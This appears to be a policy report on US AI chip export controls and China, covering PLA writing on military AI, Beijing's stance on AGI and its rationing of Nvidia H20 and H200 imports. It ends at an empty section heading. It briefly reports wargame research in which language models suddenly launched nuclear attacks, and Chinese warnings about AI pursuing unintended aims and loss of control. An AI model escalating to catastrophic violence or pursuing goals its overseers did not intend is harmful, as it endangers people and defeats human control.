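In April 2024, a year and a half after the October 2022 rule, PLA experts wrote in the party newspaper *Study Times* that AI would be a "key variable" in changing the rules of war. They discussed command systems, drone networks and the use of cloud computing to process data in sea battles, according to the South China Morning Post. Cloud computing runs on processors in data centres, so their plans depended on chips whether or not the experts mentioned them.

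For RAND's broader review, Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The research articles came from 16 journals that the PLA publishes or that its researchers often write for. The main subject was the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. PLA researchers were working on AI to recognise ships and aircraft, combine data from different services, coordinate swarms of drones and keep communications running under jamming. Others wanted AI to manage warehouses and predict when equipment would break down.

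In PLA Daily, two officers from an air defence brigade compared the future kill chain to a system for dispatching orders. Commanders would post a list of targets in real time, and software would assign each one to a suitable weapon, much as an app assigns a taxi to a passenger. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions in this way, and no evidence of a working system. Reports of AI in military warehouses were more concrete.

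According to these articles, PLA researchers still lacked good data, particularly for air combat and underwater operations, and their algorithms still struggled with small samples. The researchers thought commanders knew too little about AI to ask it sensible questions or recognise its limits. They also feared hidden backdoors, false information from the enemy and mistakes so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. Wang and colleagues did not report chip supply as an obstacle.

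Some of the proposed solutions, such as using models with fewer parameters, would reduce the need for compute. But the researchers said their problem was a lack of data, so this is weak evidence that they were short of chips.

The two reviews are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Most of the writers in Bresnick's sample feared that military AI would make war between great powers more likely, while Wang and colleagues found little about escalation. Chinese experts may have changed their minds, but the difference may also come from the sources. Bresnick searched for articles about deterrence and strategic stability, while the RAND team mostly used engineering journals. The RAND team's choice could also have hidden worries about chips, since none of its 16 journals specialises in semiconductors. Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles, and they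 had no good way to tell which articles mattered.

In a 2026 commentary on the war in Iran, PLA Daily urged the PLA to bring AI into service faster, according to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare. It described the American and Israeli campaign as the first to use AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. Its priority for the PLA was situational awareness, meaning systems that track the enemy in real time, warn of threats and predict what the enemy will do.

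This commentary is stronger evidence of official thinking than an engineer's journal article, because the armed forces' own newspaper was telling officers what to learn from a real war, but it is weaker evidence than an order or a budget. It implies a military demand for compute, but does not show how many chips the PLA needs or whether commanders believed they had too few.

### Whether chips moved up the list

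These texts contain no good evidence that Chinese military writers worried more about chips after October 2022. A Chinascope summary of a PLA Daily article from January 2026 lists data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat, but not computing power, which writers had listed with data and algorithms before 2020. The summary may have left it out, so this doesn't show that computing power had become less important. But if the American controls had caused alarm across the PLA's research institutes, one would expect some trace of it in more than 100 articles and reports.

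One possible explanation is that the PLA has enough chips for its present work, much of which needs only a few. Another is that military researchers regard supply as a job for civilian ministries and companies such as Huawei. Censorship could also be responsible, because export controls made any chip shortage more sensitive just as Chinese experts were becoming less free to disagree with the party. Published articles cannot show which explanation is right.

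Chinese military writers give different reasons for valuing computing power and the chips that provide it. PLA Daily's contributors wanted computing power to find targets and make decisions faster. Writers raised Chinese origin when discussing hardware, as in the papers on helicopters and anti-aircraft weapons, and Guo feared losing access to foreign technology altogether. Xi, whose words carry far more authority, had already argued for secure supply in his 2018 speech to scientists. Secure supply therefore has stronger backing than military use as a reason to make chips in China. The military writers mainly explain what the PLA would do with the chips.

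## Whether Beijing seeks the same kind of AI, 2025 and 2026

The American argument about a general lead in AI rests on two beliefs: that AI will soon match or surpass people at most mental work, and that scale produces such AI, so the country that trains the largest models on the most chips will get there first. A government that believes both will treat a chip shortage as an emergency, while one that doubts either can wait for its own factories to catch up.

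*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington that key members of the Biden administration shared. They feared that China would overturn the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and Chan writes that this fear became a central reason for the chip controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* argues for looser controls. It says the case for strict ones depends on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, being close, and that progress seems to have plateaued. The models of 2026 show that progress had not plateaued, but the case for strict controls does depend on what one expects from AI.

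### What each capital learned from DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

V3 was cheap to train largely because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in V3's case about 37 billion of 671 billion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly half what the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would need. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost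 almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but Americans disagreed about what it meant for export controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them. Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and that this had to end. Lutnick's side had the better technical argument. Nvidia's H800 had been legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success partly reflected a gap in the rules. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's methods and run them on far more chips.

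Beijing mostly celebrated DeepSeek's success. Within weeks the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and Li's main message to China's mobile operators was to make better use of the compute they had. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, says that DeepSeek's success encouraged Beijing to put openly available models at the centre of its AI policy. Her argument appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

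Chinese officials thus seem to have decided they could accept a shortage of compute. The companies were more worried about it. Liang had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A month after R1 appeared, Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI hardware over three years.

### Adoption across the economy

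When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change. He did not mention AGI. In August the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, government and international cooperation. It set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for AI agents, AI-equipped devices and similar applications, but no comparable target for building the world's most capable model.

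Chan compares the plan to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy. He points out that nobody won the internet and that countries competed to make the most of it. He thinks Chinese policymakers see AI similarly, as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. They also seem less worried about coming second. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical method once someone else has shown that it works. If he is right, a delay of a few months would do China little harm.

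Beijing's spending fits this picture. The Politburo first used a term often translated as AGI in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. ChinaTalk reports that the projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Chan also expected that if Beijing were secretly racing, it would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop laboratories from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw no sign of any of these. In testimony to the House committee on China two months later, Chan (2026) said flatly that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

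Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had reached a similar view in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in June 2025. He found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top and argued that the story of a race served Western companies. But according to the introduction to an English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. This is a serious gap, because a secret programme would probably be in that sector.

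China needs many chips even if it puts adoption first. Suppose a billion people each asked a 70-billion-parameter model 100 questions a day and got 500-token answers. At two operations per parameter per token, the answers would take 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, slightly more than it took to train the model. About 200,000 H100s would have to run constantly, and more in practice, because chips do less useful work per second when answering questions than in training. AI agents and reasoning models such as R1 would need many more, since they generate far longer texts. Beijing therefore has a strong economic reason to want a lot of compute, even if it doubts that AGI is near. But it can meet this need with many mediocre chips, and it can adjust the pace of adoption to what Chinese factories can supply.

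### The case that Beijing wants AGI too

Johnson (2025) makes the fullest argument on the other side in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. He thinks Beijing is pursuing adoption and AGI together. In his view, adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while research on the most advanced models could give China general intelligence that no foreigner controls.

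Xi told scientists in 2018 to venture into AI's "uncharted zones" and told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Local governments have gone further by backing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The city of Beijing and two national ministries have supported the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020, and in 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province has a three-year plan for AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including robotics and brain-inspired systems.

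Much of this depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, which can handle many kinds of task, as current chatbots do. Chan thinks most official texts use the second, broader meaning. A People's Daily article after the 2023 Politburo meeting contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which does one job. Beijing's municipal measures mostly describe the usual support for data, compute and applications.

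The People's Daily article supports Chan's side less than he suggests. In his own translation, it says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can reason like a human and solve new problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. But the article does not suggest that such a system would improve itself rapidly or give its owner a decisive advantage, the ideas that make AGI a race.

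Johnson's argument is weaker where he relies on texts without the disputed phrase. He says a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry wrote AGI into industrial strategy, but the passage he quotes is about "general large models" for manufacturing, which are ordinary language models. He treats the AI Plus plan's support for agents as support for "applied AGI". He also concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. His stronger point is that a government can want both wide adoption and advanced research. Xi clearly wanted both in April 2025, when he asked for advances in basic theory as well as AI software and hardware that were "autonomous and controllable". But that phrase again refers to secure supply, and a country can want independence in AI without expecting AGI soon.

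### A warning in PLA Daily

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which partly fills the gap that Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged. Its authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, belonged to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders. Hu, a designer of wargaming systems, had received a military merit citation from Xi. They spelled out the Chinese term once and then used the English abbreviation AGI, so the translation is not in doubt.

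Rong and Hu argued that AI does more than improve existing weapons. They said AGI would react faster than people and know more, and would cause the most disruption by speeding up science and technology. This is very close to the American argument for a general lead. They also thought AGI could make war more likely. If it favoured the attacker, the best defence would be to strike first, and leaders with better predictions might become overconfident and gamble. They urged the PLA to focus first on learning to work with AGI and on guarding against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

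They were equally worried about control. They wrote that a commander who lets AGI fire weapons entrusts human lives to a machine, but that refusing to do so sacrifices much of AGI's deterrent value. They cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. They also cited wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

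The article shows that senior PLA academics had thought about AGI in terms that an American strategist would recognise. It is much weaker evidence that the PLA expected AGI soon. Rong and Hu gave no date, and their idea of AGI was rather loose, since they called today's language models a representative form of it. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang warned that whenever people think they have covered 90 percent of the distance to more general AI, they may have barely passed 10 percent. Rong and Hu also did not mention chips or compute, so their article does not show whether China needed H100s.

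The article also had no visible follow-up. According to its translator, Chinese military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models and connecting AI to command systems. Discussion may have continued in secret, but if the leadership had wanted officers to prepare for AGI, the newspaper they read should have published more articles about AGI.

### One sentence in the five-year plan

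In March 2026 China adopted its plan for 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan noted that it was the first since large language models became popular and Washington restricted AI chips. In one sentence, the drafters encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robotics, and say China will explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In the next, they deal separately with "general-purpose large models". Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the first phrase can therefore no longer mean just general-purpose AI. She is probably right, because the drafters would hardly have needed two names for the same thing.

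Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, although the 2017 AI plan had mentioned the term once in passing. Trivium also thinks the word "explore" was a hedge. The consultancy suggests that Beijing is not convinced that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. By contrast, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in semiconductors and other technologies that China still buys abroad.

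Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in the idea but not convinced that it will transform everything soon. Chinese leaders' wording supports her, since they are far more emphatic about chips than about AGI. If they wanted chips mainly to reach AGI, they would probably stress AGI at least as much, so they seem to have other reasons for wanting chips.

### What the laboratories want and what they can afford

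The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than Beijing does. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty and that self-improving superintelligence will follow.

Some of Chinese developers' talk about AGI is salesmanship, and the term may mean less to them than it does to developers in California. Alvin Graylin, who talked to Chinese developers at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, found that they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. Some prominent figures reject the goal altogether. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China should use AI to solve practical problems of development.

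The Chinese developers are all short of compute. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones. Alibaba's three-year budget is less than the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The American controls are one cause of the shortage and lack of capital is another, as Chan told Congress. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. The developers also said they still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries, and lost engineering time whenever they had to adapt a model to Chinese hardware.

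It is hard to say whether a lack of chips or a lack of belief in imminent AGI has held China back more. In early 2025 ChinaTalk argued that it was the lack of belief. By one estimate, China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small data centres and many were underused. An investor or official who expected AGI soon would have tried to pool them. This argument is fairer to the state, which could have forced companies to pool their chips, than to the companies, which could not seize one another's chips and had to plan around changing American rules.

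The shortage may also have influenced what Chinese developers believe. Qian suggests that companies short of chips have an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive, just as American companies with plenty of chips have an incentive to believe in scale. If so, the controls helped produce the Chinese doubts about scale that now look like a difference in national outlook. Those doubts might fade if chips became plentiful.

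### Self-improving AI

The strongest argument for treating a small lead as decisive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI, which then does better research. A laboratory needs chips both to run many copies of its automated researchers and to carry out the experiments they design. A country that starts this process first, with the most compute, might pull steadily further ahead.

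American laboratories expect to reach advanced AI mainly by automating programming. Qian found that Chinese scientists more often describe a slower process, in which AI improves through experience in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), would first build a "brain" that can handle language and images, then give it hands and feet and let it learn from what happens when it acts. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese robotics research, also think AI needs physical experience. This view has reached China's top leadership. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, thinks a machine with general intelligence must cope with its physical and social surroundings as well as process data. If this view is right, China's robot factories are an asset and its lack of chips matters less.

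But Chinese laboratories' work increasingly resembles that of American ones. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, and Qian warns against judging Chinese ambitions by whether people use American terms. Some Chinese developers now come close to using those terms. In March Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI models, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum to expect "self-evolution" to dominate the field for the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement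 "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

By late 2026 at least some Chinese developers held beliefs about AI that imply chips are decisive. The state could benefit from their models without sharing those beliefs, and the PLA could adopt the models too. The laboratories' plans therefore matter more than how Xi talks about AI to American officials worried about capabilities, although Xi's view matters more for predicting whether Beijing will let the laboratories buy American chips.

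### Chinese leaders in the second half of 2026

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, in a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of world economic growth. He wanted all industries to use it and encouraged open-source development. He did not mention AGI or a race, and he criticised countries that overstretch the idea of national security in AI. Since he was addressing foreign governments, he had reason to leave out any military ambitions.

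Xi said in the speech that governments must keep improving their measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She is not sure that he shares the worry, common among Western researchers, that very capable systems might pursue goals of their own. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese regulators still understood safety mainly as control over information.

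Chan's signs of a race had also become less clear. Xi was still promoting open models, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. DeepSeek was now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. In February, Chan could say that Beijing was doing nothing of the kind. Still, neither development amounts to a national AGI project, and a government might restrict its best models simply to protect commercial secrets.

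Meanwhile, the two governments were increasingly using different language about AI. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang argued that AI had raised productivity in the technology sector but hardly anywhere else. In *China's AI Strategy*, another Chinese scholar, Di Dongsheng, says he expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. Neither man speaks for the government, but their scepticism is consistent with a policy of judging AI by what it does for the economy.

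The clearest sign of a change came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue aims that people never intended and endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, however. Some Chinese readers took the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and others may see the article as the journal's own opinion. On 19 November Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's official record of the meeting gives little detail.

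If China's leaders expected an intelligence explosion, they would have much the same reason as Washington to want the most chips, and a new reason to fear a race. By early December, Xi had not said in public that he expected one.

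## What Beijing did when American chips were offered, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China two chips that Washington had previously blocked, the H20 in July and the more powerful H200 in December. Chinese companies wanted both, but Beijing talked them out of buying the H20 and let in only a small share of the H200s. A government racing for a general lead in AI would probably have let them all in.

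### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. On 14 July, after trade talks in which China agreed to resume rare earth exports, Nvidia said Washington had promised to grant the licences. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology.

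On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features and that American experts had described ways to shut Nvidia's chips down remotely. It did not identify a back door in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there was one. The worry had some basis, because a bill introduced in the Senate that May would have required exported AI chips to verify their location.

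In August Chinese officials advised companies against using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to press reports. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, roughly 1 percent of H20 sales in the quarter before the ban took hold. By then regulators had also told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

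### The H200s in Hong Kong

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. It computes as fast as the H100, which gives it more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), and has 141 gigabytes of memory. In January 2026 BIS replaced its near-automatic refusals with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American tester had checked the chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also incurred a 25 percent tariff, and the detour would not have reassured Chinese buyers who already feared tampering.

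In the week BIS announced the rule, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. At the end of the month, a few large internet companies reportedly received a first, conditional approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

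By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Another source said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. According to a July report cited in the story, officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The report also said Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running the finished models.

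Nvidia's accounts suggest somewhat higher deliveries. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $27,000 each, a price reported for Chinese buyers early in the year, that would buy about 90,000 H200s. Some of these may have stopped in Hong Kong. A reasonable guess is that 30,000 to 90,000 licensed chips had reached the mainland by November, plus an unknown number through intermediaries.

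The Hong Kong estimate is harder to reconcile with the accounts. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, so either suppliers still owned most of them or the estimate is too high. Nvidia then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had no current plans to send more, but did not say why. Beijing's reluctance is one plausible reason, but Nvidia made the decision, so the small number of arrivals does not reflect only what Beijing wanted.

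### The licences Washington granted

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records, which the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records cover applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Applicants requested 3,444,160 chips, of which 879,868, or about a quarter, were approved. BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", so they are evidence of what Washington would allow, not of what China received.

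The committee objected most to the buyers. Of the approved chips, 272,000 (31 percent) were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies: 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. But according to Jeong (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added it in January 2025, and added the other three in June 2026. Critics prefer the 31 percent figure, but only 17 percent of the chips were for a company already on the list when BIS approved the sales.

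BIS uses its own Entity List to restrict exports, so being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from receiving American chips. The Pentagon can also list civilian firms that contribute to military-civil fusion, so a listed company is not necessarily part of the PLA. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, still found the approvals surprising and doubted that BIS had reviewed the security risks properly. The applications also named several intermediaries that the committee described as possible fronts for smuggling. Nvidia had rated the risk of diversion through them as low.

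The records show that the American government was less worried about direct military use than its rules implied. They also show that on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, which gives some idea of demand.

### How much Huawei and SMIC can make

Neither company publishes the number of AI chips it makes, and outside estimates vary a lot. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. Bresnick cites a figure of 750,000 for 2026, nearly four times as many. By Huawei's own specifications, an Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H200. If the 750,000 chips are Ascend 950s, their combined speed would equal that of roughly 380,000 H200s. The chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could do more calculation than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

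In late 2025, SMIC could process just over a million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, counted in eight-inch equivalents. Most of this capacity is for older chips, and SMIC does not disclose how much can make advanced processors, so the total is a poor guide to its AI chip output. A commentary in Caixin's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026) puts Chinese contract chipmakers at less than 12 percent of global capacity and Chinese memory makers at less than 6 percent. Memory may be the tighter limit on AI chip production, since Washington also restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory.

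### Four explanations for Beijing's reluctance

Observers have explained Beijing's conduct in four main ways, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What Beijing should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Keep American chips out of work that Huawei's chips can do, and allow them where Huawei's fall short |
| Fear of tampering or a cut-off | Keep all American chips out of sensitive networks, and avoid systems that need a steady American supply |
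| Bargaining | Let chips in when Washington gives something in return |
| Low need | Leave companies free to buy, and see few orders |

Low need for American chips is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least for companies. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the American limits, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

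China as a whole was also giving up a lot of computing power. *From scale to strength* (Sun, 2026), by an economist at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts the country's AI computing capacity in September 2025 at 1,053 exaflops, or about 10²¹ operations a second. On paper, 600,000 H200s can do about 590 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, the usual measure for such figures in China. Admitting the Hong Kong stock would have raised the national total by more than half. Chinese officials may have thought they could wait, but they almost certainly knew the chips would make a difference.

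The PLA itself could still need few of these chips. It could not lawfully buy them, and much of its work requires only a few hundred, which it could get in other ways. The ministries that would normally handle such imports are responsible for industry and planning, so the rationing is evidence of civilian officials' priorities but very weak evidence of whether PLA officers wanted H200s.

Bargaining is a better-supported explanation. Washington reopened H20 sales as part of a deal on rare earths, and small numbers of chips began to enter China in the months before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. But disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after that meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing also handled the H200 differently from goods it openly bargains over, such as rare earths.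 It announces its rare-earth controls and suspends them until a stated date, so Washington knows what it is getting, whereas it dealt with the H200 largely through private instructions to companies and customs agents.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. If China was refusing finished American chips as a negotiating tactic, one aim was to get the memory Huawei needs to make its own AI chips.

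Fear of tampering fits the regulator's questions and the advice to keep the H20 out of government work, but it does not explain why Beijing then let some of China's largest internet companies install 10,000 H200s each. The risk is perhaps smaller in a data centre that only trains models, but the regulator had given no sign that it trusted the H200 more than the H20. Fear of a cut-off is a more convincing reason to avoid long-term dependence, especially after Lutnick described dependence as the American goal. But a planner worried only about losing supply would have imported the 600,000 chips quickly, while they were available.

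Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains the pattern best. Huawei's chips can compete with the H20 at running finished models, which is the H20's strength, and Beijing turned the H20 away almost completely. The H200 is much better at training, which Chinese developers still find difficult on Huawei's chips, and Beijing let some in for that purpose. The RTX Pro 5500 could be an exception. It would compete directly with Huawei's products, so this explanation will look much weaker if Beijing lets in millions of the cards.

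Protecting Chinese chipmakers and securing China's chip supply are hard to separate as motives, however. A government that wants Huawei to eventually replace Nvidia has to make sure Huawei has customers now, while its chips are worse than Nvidia's. Officials could want that for jobs and profits, or because they expect Washington to cut China off in a crisis, and they would treat chip imports the same way in either case.

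Neither side of the American debate had expected Beijing to ration the chips. Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers dependent on them needed Beijing's consent, which it did not get. Supporters of strict controls had feared that China would use every available chip to catch up. The rationing made the H200 decision less risky than they had warned, but Washington cannot rely on it continuing, because Beijing could admit the chips held in Hong Kong at any time.

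### Chips and defence in the five-year plan

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 gives the most authoritative statement of what the protected industry is for. Chapter 8 of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by the EU-funded project EUCLERA, promises "unconventional measures" (others translate this as "extraordinary measures") to bring "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The drafters say they chose these fields because they are strategically critical or are weak links in industrial and supply chains. The same chapter names AI chips in a box on frontier research that also covers nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration.

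The reasoning is mostly about secure supply. *Beijing Calls for "Extraordinary Measures" to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency* (Goodrich, 2025) quotes a People's Daily editorial on the Central Committee's earlier recommendations for the plan. The editorial said the phrase "extraordinary measures" signalled a "profound mobilization" to overcome Western containment and win the competition between major powers. Winning that competition could include a general lead in technology, so that goal overlaps with secure supply here.

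Goodrich doubts that such a mobilization will work as well for chips as its organisers hope. Xi used similar language in 2015 to launch a campaign against poverty, in which officials faced hard targets and allegedly falsified statistics to meet them. Beijing could relocate villagers to places with more jobs, but it has no comparable shortcut for research. Goodrich expects China to make real progress towards self-sufficiency by 2030, and expects officials to declare success whatever the results.

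On 6 March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would direct hundreds of billions of yuan, and possibly as much as a trillion, to chips, commercial satellites and computing power. A trillion yuan is about $145 billion, while the first phase of the national chip fund raised $21 billion. But Zheng's figure covers all three industries, and Caixin gives no breakdown.

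The plan covers the armed forces separately, in chapters 55 and 56, and repeats that ultimate responsibility for the military rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi. Neither the planning commission nor the industry ministry speaks for the PLA. Only Xi can speak for both the military and the planners, and he had publicly argued for domestic chips largely on grounds of independence.

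Chapter 55 calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, and of ways to counter an enemy's. It also calls for better information networks and more use of data to build "an intelligent military system". Chapter 56 calls for a better channel for the armed forces to adopt advanced civilian science, and for more compatible civilian and military standards. Neither chapter mentions chips or computing power, which fits the military journals' emphasis on data.

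The omission is only weak evidence that the PLA does not care about chips. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says the industries in the plan reflect priorities that civilian and military officials developed together. If so, the PLA may have helped put chips in chapter 8 and had no need to ask for them again. The plan's structure does suggest a division of labour in which civilian officials secure the supply of chips and the armed forces work out how to use what the civilian economy produces.

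### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

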